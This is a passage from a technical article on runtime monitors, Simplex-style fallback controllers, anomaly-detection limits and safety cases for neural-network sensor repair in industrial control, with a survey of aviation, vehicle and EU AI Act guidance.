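Every guarantee described so far, proved or statistical, holds only for stated inputs. If a sensor fails in a way those inputs don't cover, the network still outputs numbers, which may look normal. The system therefore needs a monitor, a component that checks inputs or outputs during operation and can reject them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats monitoring as the runtime counterpart of design-time assurance, so each assumption behind a proof becomes something to check while the system runs.

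During operation, a monitor has only the faulty signal and the reconstruction, like the detector in Pal and Johnson's design. It cannot compare the reconstruction with the clean signal, as offline verification does, because the clean signal is not available.

It can still test whether the input fits the assumptions of the proof. Suppose the verified set contains all weighted averages of recorded healthy signals $p_i$, plus one spike of up to 0.2 in the direction $v$. The monitor then looks for weights $\lambda_i$ and a spike size $\alpha$ such that

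$$s' = \sum_i \lambda_i p_i + \alpha v, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1, \quad |\alpha| \le 0.2$$

The check solves one linear program for each possible spike position, so a signal of 100 samples needs 100. If none has a solution, the input lies outside the verified set and the proof doesn't apply. If one does, the input is in the set, but the true signal may still differ from the one found. For example, a sensor whose reading drifts from 0.5 to 0.7 can produce exactly the same signal as a healthy process whose pressure has risen to 0.7. The proof then guarantees that the model accurately reconstructs the drifted signal, although the true pressure is still 0.5.

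### Checks and their blind spots

A monitor can check the range of each reading and its change since the last sample with only a few comparisons. The limits have to match the verified faults. If they match the healthy signal instead, the monitor will reject the spikes that the autoencoder is meant to repair.

Slow faults pass both tests. If a healthy pressure can change by up to 0.02 per sample, a drift of 0.001 per sample stays within that limit. After 50 samples, though, the reading is wrong by 0.05, which is all of the deviation permitted in the pressure example. A frozen sensor also passes, unless the engineer adds a test for readings that stay constant for too long. Abboush and colleagues use a learned detector partly because rule-based evaluation is poor at finding faults that no rule covers.

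Agreement with a physical model is a stronger test, but someone has to build and validate the model. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes such checks at SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working treatment plant in Singapore for security research. The checks test invariants, which are relations that hold whenever the plant works normally. For example, a tank's level should rise when its inlet is open and its outlet is shut. The researchers saw no false alarms in normal operation, though they warn that this depends on invariants that capture every aspect of the process. The checks can't distinguish a natural fault from an attack, but this matters little for control because the reading is wrong either way.

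A model that predicts each reading from the previous one can miss a drift. When the pressure reading is already wrong by 0.05, the process model multiplies that error by 1.1, so the next prediction is wrong by 0.055. The drifting sensor's next reading is wrong by 0.051. The two differ by only 0.004, which noise can easily hide. Predicting many steps ahead without new readings doesn't help much in this process, because an initial error of 0.01 grows past 0.05 within 17 steps.

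A second sensor can reveal the drift directly but requires more hardware. If the two sensors disagree, the monitor can detect that one is wrong but cannot identify which. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also notes that duplicated components remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design errors, and argues for using different algorithms or types of sensor.

Computing the reconstruction error takes almost no extra computation if the autoencoder is already running. The error can show that an input is unusual, but not that the repair is correct. Suppose the true value is 0.5 and a spike raises the reading to 0.8. A perfect repair outputs 0.5, so the reconstruction error is 0.3. If the network outputs 0.7 instead, the error is only 0.1, although the repair is wrong by 0.2. A small error can therefore mean either that the input is healthy or that the repair failed.

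The check that needs the most computation bounds the model's output online, over a set of inputs centred on the current one. For the battery model, this took up to 92 seconds per input, which would be far too slow for most control loops. Interval bounds are faster to compute but may be too wide to be useful. Even a tight bound shows only how far the output could move if the input were slightly different, not whether the output is correct.

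### Handing control to a fallback

When a monitor rejects an output, the system needs something else to act on. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module chooses between a high-performance controller and a simpler one that engineers can prove safe. The module switches to the simpler controller when the high-performance controller's actions may become unsafe, and switches back when the system is stable. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the safe controller typically stops the system or applies classical control methods.

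For a learned estimator, the fallback controller must not depend on the signal that the monitor rejected. It could use a second sensor, or it could move a valve to a fixed safe position, which requires no sensor reading.

The fallback also has to take over in time. Let $R$ be the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the process within its limits. If detection and switching together take a time $T$, then

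$$x(t+T) \in R$$

must hold for every state the process can reach in that time, whatever the learned model outputs.

The recoverable region is usually smaller than the safe one. In the pressure process, the deviation grows by 10 percent per step without control, and the limit is 0.06. Suppose the fallback is a small relief valve that lowers the pressure by 0.005 per step. It can stop the rise only below 0.05, where 10 percent growth adds less than the valve removes. If the pressure starts 0.02 above target and a bad reading makes the main controller raise it by 0.01 per step, the deviation goes to 0.0320, 0.0452 and 0.0597. After two steps, the valve can still bring the pressure down. After three, the pressure is still just within its limit, but the next step takes the deviation to 0.0607 even with the valve open, so a monitor that waited for the limit would act too late.

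Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues tested this condition on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). They calculated the recoverable region in advance. For each range of path curvature, their program divided the robot's possible position and heading errors into cells. It kept a cell if set propagation proved that the fallback would bring the robot from there to a stable core region without exceeding the limit. The calculation took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop.

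While the robot drives, the decision module predicts the state that the main controller's next action will lead to and looks up whether that state is recoverable for the curvature ahead. If it isn't, the fallback takes over, and the main controller regains control only after the robot reaches the core region. Over 81,749 decisions, the lookup took an average of 0.028 milliseconds and a maximum of 4.13 milliseconds, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

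In a simulation with the same equations as the proof, looking one step ahead was enough. The researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. A more detailed simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise gave worse results, and the real robot did worse still:

| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, detailed simulation | Largest deviation, real robot | Takeovers on the robot | Limit violations on the robot |
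|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The figures cover circular paths and combine all the fallback configurations. The proof was correct for its equations, but the equations left out wheel slip and motor delays. The longer look-ahead, tuned by trial and error, compensates for these effects. There were no violations in 70 takeovers, but the true violation rate could still be about 4 percent. Jäger and colleagues suggest including these effects in the offline proof, which would replace the tuning.

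The faults were in the steering commands, and the decision module relied on the robot's own position estimate. If an autoencoder supplied that estimate, a faulty reconstruction could give both the main controller and the decision module a wrong position, so the decision module would need a separate source for the state.

### Repair and alarm need opposite guarantees

An autoencoder $f$ that repairs a faulty signal $s'$ needs an upper limit $\varepsilon$ on how far its output can deviate from the clean signal $s$, so that $|f(s')_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every sample $i$.

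An autoencoder that raises an alarm needs a lower limit on its reconstruction error. For every abnormal input $a$ in a set $A$, at least one sample must exceed the alarm threshold $\tau$:

$$\max_i |a_i - f(a)_i| > \tau$$

A network that copies its input exactly shows the difference. If a fault changes a healthy signal by less than ε, the network's output is also within ε of the healthy signal, so the network satisfies the first condition for such faults. But its reconstruction error is always zero, so it never raises an alarm.

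The two conditions do meet inside the verified input set. If a spike of size $d$ hits sample $i$ and the repair is accurate to within ε, the triangle inequality gives

$$|s'_i - f(s')_i| \ge d - \varepsilon$$

With a spike of 0.2 and an ε of 0.05, the reconstruction error at the sample with the spike is at least 0.15. On a healthy signal, the error is at most 0.05. Any threshold between 0.05 and 0.15 catches every spike of that size and raises no false alarms on healthy signals in the set. This works only if the alarm uses the largest error in the signal, because an average can hide a single bad sample.

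The alarm matters most for faults outside the verified set, where the repair guarantee doesn't apply. An engineer can use a verifier to find the smallest reconstruction error over a set of abnormal inputs, but has to define that set first. The set of all abnormal inputs is unbounded and surrounds the healthy signals. Inputs near its inner edge are almost identical to healthy ones, so their reconstruction error has no useful lower bound.

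### Abnormal inputs that look normal

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, show that an autoencoder trained on healthy data can also reconstruct other inputs well, even ones very far from the training data. This contradicts the usual assumption that it will reconstruct anything but healthy data badly.

The linear case explains why. A trained linear autoencoder projects its input onto the few directions in which the healthy data vary most. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, with unit length and at right angles, the reconstruction of an input $a$ is $aVV^T$. Any input of the form $a = cV^T$ lies in the span of these directions, and since $V^TV$ is the identity,

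$$aVV^T = cV^TVV^T = cV^T = a$$

The reconstruction is perfect however large $c$ is. For example, if two healthy sensors always agree and read between 0 and 1, the network learns the diagonal on which both readings are equal. It then reconstructs (100, 100) as accurately as (0.5, 0.5).

ReLU networks can fail the same way. Beyond the training data there may be a region where no unit switches on or off, so the network is linear there. Bouman and Heskes trained small networks on artificial two-dimensional data and found near-perfect reconstruction well outside the data and, in one case, between two clusters. Sigmoid units flatten out at extreme inputs, which largely prevents the failure well outside the data, but a sigmoid network still reconstructed some points between clusters better than many normal points.

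They also tested a convolutional autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of two numbers. They decoded a point far from the codes of the training images and got a shape that was none of the three digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal image was 8.47. Any threshold low enough to flag this shape would also flag every normal image.

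The researchers searched for these failures deliberately, so the results don't show how often a real fault would go undetected. The failures also appeared or disappeared depending on the random starting weights, the choice of digits and even the training round. But some sensor faults shift readings in a direction the alarm can miss. If two pressure sensors share a reference voltage that is off by 20 percent, two readings of 0.5 both become 0.6, which is still on the diagonal. A range check would catch the pair of 100s but not this one. An attacker who knows the network can also search for such blind spots to hide a manipulation from the alarm.

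Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for well-reconstructed anomalies before relying on a network. With a code of two numbers, a grid search is enough. For longer codes, they suggest decoding many codes and using gradients to move towards inputs that are abnormal but have a low reconstruction error. Finding such an input gives the engineer a reason to retrain or reject the network, but an unsuccessful search doesn't rule out anomalies among the inputs it didn't try.

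### An alarm with a proved lower limit

Diop and Plantevit (2026), in *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, change the bottleneck so that distant inputs cannot pass through it. Each number in the code of their network, DIFFINT, belongs to a box in the input space, with a learned interval for every feature. The number depends on how well the input fits that box compared with the others. An input far outside all the boxes gives nearly the same "empty" code $f_0$, wherever it lies. The decoder $g$ then outputs nearly the same reconstruction, $g(f_0)$, and the error grows with the input's distance from that point. For an input $x$ with $d$ features, the mean absolute error satisfies

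$$\text{MAE}(x) \ge \frac{1}{d}\,\|x - g(f_0)\|_1 - \frac{L}{\sqrt{d}}\,\kappa$$

Here $\kappa$ limits how far the code can be from the empty code, and $L$ limits how fast the decoder's output can change with the code. If an input differs from $g(f_0)$ by 0.9 on average and the last term is 0.1, the error is at least 0.8.

The standard decoder has no known value of $L$, so Diop and Plantevit built a certified variant that keeps $L$ close to 1. In tests on six datasets, no input outside the boxes violated the bound. However, the variant lowered the mean AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, from 0.908 to 0.851. The drop ranged from 0.01 on one medical dataset to 0.147 on a dataset of glass samples.

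The absence of violations confirms that the software matches the theorem, but the theorem covers few of the anomalies an alarm has to catch. It applies only when the input lies outside the boxes in every active feature, meaning every feature whose intervals exclude some values. A range check with the same limits would reject such an input without a neural network. Diop and Plantevit acknowledge that the usual anomaly has only a few abnormal features. Such an anomaly fits its matching boxes much less well, but the theorem sets no lower limit on its error. A spike in one of 100 samples is an anomaly of this kind, and so is the shared voltage fault, which can occur without any single reading leaving its range.

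### Detection and false-alarm rates

Without a proof that an alarm works, the case for it rests on its measured error rates. Data from the SWaT plant are a common benchmark for measuring them. *DAICS* (2020) describes once-per-second recordings of seven days of normal operation followed by four days that include 36 attacks. Some attacks falsify sensor readings, and others reverse the state of pumps or valves.

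*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors on these data. The autoencoder missed 20.3 percent of the attack samples. Its F1 score of 0.867 implies that about 95 percent of its alarms were correct and that it raised false alarms on about 0.6 percent of normal samples. Principal component analysis missed 30.8 percent of the attack samples but raised false alarms on only about 0.1 percent of normal samples. It trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 117 seconds for the autoencoder.

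Even these figures are probably optimistic. Ozbek and colleagues chose the alarm threshold using labelled attacks, which a new plant wouldn't have. They also split the samples at random, so the autoencoder could train on one second of data and be tested on the next.

A false-alarm rate of 0.6 percent means about 20 false alarms an hour at one sample per second. The share of alarms that were correct is high mainly because 12 percent of the samples came from attacks. If only one sample in 10,000 were faulty, the same detector would raise more than 70 false alarms for every correct one.

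Counting samples also hides which attacks the detector missed. The attacks lasted from two minutes to nine hours, and a nine-hour attack alone would supply 32,400 of the 54,621 attack samples. A detector could find that one attack, miss the other 35 and still detect 59 percent of the samples. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) counts whole attacks instead. It compares two methods and reports three attacks that both missed. However, it counts an alert up to 15 minutes after an attack as a detection. An alert that late may help an operator investigate, but it is no use to a fallback that has to act within seconds.

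Some other studies use point adjustment, which counts every sample of an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. *PhaseNet++* (2026) doesn't use point adjustment, and it sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on validation data, much as conformal prediction would. About 1 percent of healthy windows should then raise a false alarm, as long as the plant doesn't change. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026), which uses a recurrent network rather than an autoencoder, reports missing 0.8 percent of anomalous sequences and raising false alarms on 2.1 percent of normal ones. But 45 percent of its test sequences were anomalous, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of Ozbek and colleagues.

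Detection results for one system are a poor guide to results for another. Abboush and colleagues tested their autoencoder on the automotive test benches, using simulated driving with injected faults. It missed 0.8 percent of the faults in the petrol engine and 4.3 percent in the electric vehicle, and at least 94 percent of its alarms were correct. *SRLR* (2025) reports that an encoder-decoder detector tested on power-grid frequency control missed a third of the attacked points, and that more than three quarters of its alarms were false.

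Contaminated training data can also make an alarm less accurate. Ozbek and colleagues added attack samples to the supposedly normal training data, as might happen when someone exports old plant records with missing labels. When the added samples equalled 10 percent of the original data, the autoencoder's F1 score fell from 0.867 to about 0.57. The F1 score of principal component analysis fell by no more than 0.045 in any of their tests.

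If every alarm triggers the fallback controller, 20 false alarms an hour would make the system almost unusable. A common remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, requiring three would reduce them from 20 an hour to about one in 50 days. In practice they tend to cluster, so the reduction would be smaller. Waiting for three alarms also delays the fallback by two seconds at SWaT's sampling rate. A large water tank can probably tolerate that delay, but Jäger and colleagues' robot broke its limit when they shortened the look-ahead by half a second.

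## Building the safety case

With a monitor and a fallback controller in place, the engineer has a calculation for the control loop, a proof about the autoencoder, measurements of its errors and tests of the monitor. A safety case combines these results into one argument that other people can check.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the pressure stays within 0.06 of its target". Evidence is a proof, a calculation or a test record. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes structured arguments that connect safety claims to evidence, assumptions and rationale.

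Most safety claims are too broad for one piece of evidence, so the engineer divides each into narrower claims and has to show that together they imply the broad one. If the narrower claims miss a case, good evidence for them may not be enough. For example, a proof about spikes and a test on clean signals don't imply safety if the sensor can also drift.

A verified output bound supports a low-level claim in the safety case, that the model's output stays within stated limits for a fixed set of weights and a specified set of inputs. A higher-level claim, such as that a vessel cannot burst, also depends on the sensor, the controller, the process and the proof's assumptions.

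### A case for the pressure loop

The top claim for the pressure loop is that the state stays within 0.06 of its target. For a gain of 0.6, the loop calculation turns this into a requirement on the autoencoder, whose total error must be at most 0.05 at every step. The budget allows 0.03 for the effect of faults and 0.02 for the error on clean inputs. Suppose the sensor's known fault is a single spike of up to 0.2 anywhere in the last 100 samples. The case then needs five supporting claims:

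| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| If the error is at most 0.05, the state stays within 0.06 | Loop calculation | The equations describe the real process |
| A spike moves the output by at most 0.03 | Verified output bound | Faults are single spikes of up to 0.2 |
| On clean inputs, the output is within 0.02 of the true pressure | Calibration runs | Operation resembles the calibration runs |
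| If an input lies outside the verified set, the fallback keeps the pressure within its limit | Monitor tests and a calculation for the fallback | The monitor recognises such inputs in time |
| The deployed program computes the verified function | Comparison of outputs and a rounding bound | Nobody changes the program afterwards |

The proof covers only signals recorded while the pressure is within 0.06 of its target, and the safety case has to show that the pressure stays in that range. The range is an invariant set for errors of up to 0.05, meaning that if the pressure starts in the range and the errors stay within that bound, the pressure remains in the range, so the argument isn't circular. The autoencoder has no full window for the first 100 steps, so another controller has to run the process until then and hand it over with the pressure in the range.

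The proof has to cover every clean signal the loop can produce, with a spike at each of the 100 positions. If the rounding bound is 0.001, the verifier has to prove a bound of 0.029 instead of 0.03.

For the clean-input claim, the engineer could record 2,995 runs of one hour each, with a reference instrument to measure the true pressure. If the error never exceeds 0.02, the engineer can claim with 95 percent confidence that at least 99.9 percent of such runs stay within 0.02. Some calibration runs should contain injected spikes, at about the rate expected in operation, because the controller's reaction to a spike changes the clean signals that follow. The engineer knows the size of each injected spike, so they can subtract it from the recording and run the autoencoder on the clean version.

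The fallback claim requires the monitor to check each input before the controller uses the output. In normal operation the reading can be up to 0.11 from the target (0.06 of real deviation and 0.05 of error), so commands of up to $0.6 \times 0.11 = 0.066$ are normal and the system can't simply block them. One wrong command of that size can move the pressure from its target to 0.066 away, which is past the limit, so a monitor that reacts one step later is too slow.

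The fallback must also work from the edge of the permitted range. At 0.06 above target, the pressure grows to 0.066 in one step, so a relief valve has to lower it by at least 0.006 per step. The small valve in the earlier example lowers it by only 0.005, so it cannot hold the pressure if it is more than 0.05 above target. The engineer can fit a larger valve or reduce ε from 0.05 to about 0.041, which keeps the pressure below 0.05 in normal operation. A relief valve also cannot raise the pressure when it is too low. If low pressure is a hazard, the case needs another fallback for it. Otherwise, the top claim should cover only the upper limit.

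### What would defeat the argument

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. Listing defeaters in advance shows which assumptions need evidence of their own.

A wrong fault model is probably the most dangerous error here, because the control loop can hide faults that the model omits. Suppose the sensor drifts until it reads 0.1 too low. The controller raises the pressure in response until the loop settles. The true pressure is then 0.12 above target, twice the limit, but the sensor shows it only 0.02 above. The signal looks normal, the input lies inside the verified set, and the proof about spikes still holds. A second sensor or regular recalibration would be needed to guard against this fault.

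The process can also change. If the uncontrolled deviation grows by 20 percent per step instead of 10, the worst-case bound on the state rises from 1.2ε to 1.5ε, which is 0.075 when ε is 0.05. If wear weakens the actuator by 20 percent, the bound rises to 0.063. Both bounds exceed the limit even though the autoencoder works as before.

Retraining replaces the weights, so the old proof no longer applies. Equal accuracy on a test set doesn't make it valid again, because two networks with the same average error can respond quite differently to a spike. Zubair and colleagues' method for uncertain weights could cover small changes in one layer, but retraining usually changes every layer.

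The deployed code may differ from the verified model even when the weights are identical. If the code that scales pressure to between 0 and 1 divides by 10 bar instead of 12, every value is 20 percent too large, and a spike of 0.2 becomes 0.24. A checksum of the weights would not detect this error. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the draft aviation standard's helpful convention of verifying the model and its input and output processing as a single unit.

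The calibration runs may also fail to represent operation, and there is no simple test for this. *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the methods it tried could isolate even a few of these factors, and every method needed careful analysis by experts.

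### Proof and statistics in one claim

The proof covers every spike in the set, regardless of how likely each one is. The calibration evidence covers 99.9 percent of runs drawn at random from a particular distribution, and the 95 percent confidence describes how reliable the sampling procedure is. Because the two results measure different things, they should not be combined into a single figure, such as 99.95 percent certainty.

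What the engineer can add up are the probabilities of the ways the case can fail. For one run,

$$P(\text{limit exceeded}) \le P(\text{clean error} > 0.02) + P(\text{undetected fault outside the set}) + P(\text{fallback fails}) + P(\text{another assumption is false})$$

The first term is at most 0.001, with 95 percent confidence. The proof's only contribution is to remove the term for spikes inside the set. An error in the verifier would belong to the last term, which nobody can estimate from calibration data.

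A defensible claim that combines a proof with statistical evidence states the conditions it depends on. If the loop equations hold, the deployed program matches the verified model, and the only faults are single spikes of up to 0.2, then with 95 percent confidence the pressure stays within 0.06 of its target in at least 99.9 percent of hour-long runs like those used for calibration. The combined claim is no stronger than its statistical part.

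Up to one run in 1,000 may therefore exceed the limit, a rate of $10^{-3}$ per hour. This is 100 times the highest rate IEC 61508 allows for its lowest integrity level. A separate relief valve with its own pressure switch could bring the rate down to that level if it fails on no more than one demand in 100 and its failures are independent of the autoencoder's errors. The monitor's fallback can't do this because the monitor doesn't trigger it when the model is inaccurate on a healthy input.

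If the engineer also tests the monitor statistically, and the calibration and the monitor test each have 95 percent confidence, the guaranteed confidence that both results are right is only 90 percent. The engineer can keep 95 percent overall by using 97.5 percent for each result, which raises the number of calibration runs from 2,995 to 3,688.

Average coverage can hide rare faults here too. Suppose spikes occur in 1 percent of runs, mostly during cold starts, when the model is also least accurate. All the runs with a clean error above 0.02 could then be among those with spikes. Such errors would still occur in only 0.1 percent of all runs, but in 10 percent of runs with spikes.

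### Re-verification after a change

Some evidence survives a change to the system. For the pressure loop, the main changes have these effects:

| Change | Loop calculation | Proof about spikes | Evidence on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Keep | Repeat | Repeat |
| Retuned controller | Repeat | Repeat if ε shrinks or new signals can occur | Repeat |
| Different type of sensor | Keep | Repeat with the new sensor's faults | Repeat |
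| Worn or rebuilt process | Repeat | Repeat if ε shrinks or new signals can occur | Repeat |
| New processor | Keep if timing is unchanged | Keep, but repeat the rounding bound | Compare outputs on recorded inputs |

The monitor and the fallback need another check in every case. Retuning the controller can be as disruptive as replacing the network. For example, raising the gain from 0.6 to 1.5 reduces the permissible ε to 0.024. If the model still needs 0.02 for clean inputs, only 0.004 is left for faults.

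EASA's concept paper on machine learning has a similar table for aviation. A developer who moves a model to a new processor has to repeat the implementation objectives but not the training objectives. Moving an approved system to a different location, such as another airport, means revisiting most of the work on data and on verifying the trained model. Using a model for a new function means revisiting almost everything. EASA also excludes models that continue to learn in operation, so the developer can verify every version before it is used.

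Proofs have an advantage over calibration runs when a model changes often. At the speed of the fuel-gauge verification, the 16 million proofs estimated earlier would take less than a day and a half on 100 computers, unattended. The 2,995 calibration runs take 125 days on one test rig, and old recordings can't fully replace them because a new model steers the process through different states.

### Guidance in aviation

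EASA's concept paper (Issue 02, March 2024) sets objectives for developers and suggests ways to meet them. Developers must verify that a model is stable under sensor noise throughout its operating domain and robust in adverse conditions. For robustness, EASA calls formal methods "promising" but notes that current research seems limited to local evaluations. EASA expects that specific methods, "e.g. formal methods", will be necessary to show that converting and optimising a model for deployment has not harmed its properties. It therefore accepts formal verification for robustness and comes close to expecting it for deployment. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* points out that EASA does not specify which tools developers must use.

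Another objective requires a quantified limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error in development and its error in operation. One formula in the concept paper limits this gap, with probability $1-\delta$, to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \log(2N/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

$N$ is the number of training examples, and $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how many examples a type of model could fit regardless of their labels. EASA admits that such limits are often too loose for neural networks. Pal and Johnson's autoencoder has roughly 22,500 weights. If $d$ equaled that number, which is probably an underestimate, a gap below 0.02 would require about 600 million training signals, and they had 2,057. Even then, the limit would apply only to the average error. EASA also accepts limits derived from a large separate test set, which is essentially what supports the 0.02 in the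 pressure case.

The severity of a failure determines how much evidence aviation authorities expect. Development assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept machine learning only below levels A and B. Engine control software is usually level A, so even with a good proof, EASA would not yet accept an autoencoder that repairs signals for an engine controller, like the T700 network.

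EASA is now turning the concept paper into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). Issue 03 extends the paper's scope to reinforcement learning and advanced automation, and was open for comment until 12 August. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the rule proposal, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. Neither NPA 2025-07 nor Issue 03 is binding yet.

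The industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also unfinished. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and a document with supporting information is to follow in mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the first release as limited to levels C and D. Verification under the draft must confirm that the data and the trained model meet their requirements, but Bezzecchi and colleagues name no compulsory technique. In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov nevertheless expects formal methods to play a large role in assuring machine learning on board aircraft.

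The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual applications instead. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function because the pilot makes the decision. The company submitted a description of the network and its operating domain, its training data and process, and test results. The FAA agreed on a way to show compliance, but did not take into account that the network is only one part of a larger system.

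Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA is concerned about the draft standard's emphasis on development processes and wants more evaluation of the finished model. Two of the properties it expects developers to specify correspond closely to the budget for the pressure loop. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes, and a verified bound limits it directly. Expected error is a statistical measure of prediction error, which calibration data can support.

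### Guidance for vehicles and industrial control

AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, is the closest published guide to the kind of safety case built above. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it in 2021. It covers safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, with a template for the safety argument at each stage. Under AMLAS, developers must verify every safety requirement by testing, formal verification or both. Bezzecchi and colleagues list AMLAS among the sources for ED-324.

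ISO/PAS 8800:2024 extends the existing safety standards for road vehicles to cover AI. It is a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard, and it doesn't require formal verification. ISO 26262, the main standard for vehicle electronics, doesn't require it for ordinary software either, but recommends it at the two highest integrity levels.

Learned components are harder to justify under IEC 61508. Its 2010 edition recommends formal proof for conventional software at safety integrity levels 2 and 3, and highly recommends it at level 4, where a developer must justify omitting it. It also advises against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at levels 2 to 4. An autoencoder that repairs signals arguably does this, so its developer would need a strong justification above level 1. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses how functional safety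 methods could apply to AI, but as a technical report it contains no requirements.

Other ISO/IEC documents cover formal methods directly. ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 gives a methodology for using them to assess the robustness of neural networks. It would help an engineer document the proof about spikes, but it does not require one. A draft of the next part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, defines stability as producing "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". For a regression model, the engineer has to add a tolerance, such as the 0.03 in the pressure case. Another ISO/IEC draft, on verifying and validating AI systems, describes theorem proving and model checking as techniques for safety-critical applications.

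Official guidance on operational technology, the hardware and software that run industrial processes, puts more weight on oversight. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and several partner agencies published principles for integrating AI into such systems. They advise operators to test AI before use, keep people responsible for safety and provide a way for the system to fail safely, but do not include formal proof among their main recommendations. A document from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, warns that testing may miss edge cases in poorly behaved AI models and concludes that monitors must limit AI systems.

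### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a safety component is a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI safety component counts as high-risk if it belongs to a product that EU law already regulates and that needs an outside conformity assessment, as many kinds of pressure equipment do. It also counts as high-risk if operators use it to manage road traffic or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity.

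Most high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the law had entered into force on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal* (Borg Bugeja, 2026), written while the law was still a proposal, explains that the earlier date is for uses such as infrastructure and the later one for regulated products. An autoencoder in a gas network would therefore probably fall under the 2027 date, and the same model sold inside a pressure vessel's safety system under the 2028 date.

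The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose, and it lists technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. It does not require formal verification. For aircraft, the Act's requirements apply through aviation law, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to them.

### Whether formal bounds add enough

Hardly any of this guidance requires formal proof, so a project has to decide whether it is worth the effort. A serious argument against it is that three pressure sensors and a rule that selects the middle reading can remove any single spike without a learned model. If the two healthy sensors are each within 0.01 of the true pressure, the middle reading is too, whatever the faulty sensor shows. This bound can be proved in one line and is five times tighter than the 0.05 bound in the pressure case.

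Testing also takes less computing time than its critics often suggest. An engineer needs about 300 million tests without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one random spike in 100 million causes an excessive error. An ordinary processor can run that many tests of a small autoencoder within about an hour. In the pressure case, the allowance for error on clean inputs is already one failure in 1,000 runs, so replacing such a test with a proof would hardly change the total probability of failure.

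The weakness of the testing argument is that it assumes faults are random, when real faults repeat. A loose connector may produce nearly the same spike every time a pump starts. If that spike is one of the rare dangerous ones, the loop fails at every start, even though the test result is correct for the distribution the engineer chose. A proof holds for every spike in the verified set, regardless of how often each one occurs.

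Redundancy depends on sensors failing independently, which is hard to demonstrate. Suppose each of three sensors fails with a probability of $10^{-4}$ per hour. If the failures are independent, two sensors fail in the same hour with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. If 5 percent of failures have a shared cause, such as ice or a common power supply, the probability is about $5 \times 10^{-6}$, more than 160 times higher. An autoencoder that infers pressure from temperature and shaft speed may still work after a fault disables all three pressure sensors. However, its verified set would have to include the loss of all three, and tolerance of that loss is much harder to prove than tolerance of one spike.

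Engineers decide whether they have tested conventional software enough partly by measuring the share of the code their tests run, but this doesn't work for neural networks. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage. EASA instead expects tests to cover all pairs of operating-domain parameters. If four parameters are each divided into 20 intervals, as few as 400 tests can cover every pair of intervals, but there are 160,000 combinations across all four parameters. These tests could easily miss a failure that occurs only when three particular conditions coincide.

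Formal tools can be useful even when they don't produce a complete proof. EASA suggests using them to search for inputs that make the model fail, then adding those inputs to the training data.

For a pressure vessel with room for three sensors and a relief valve, the sceptics are probably right that the money is better spent on hardware than on a proof. A proof is more useful where weight or access rules out extra sensors, where nobody knows how often each fault occurs, or where the model is retrained too often to repeat the physical tests each time.
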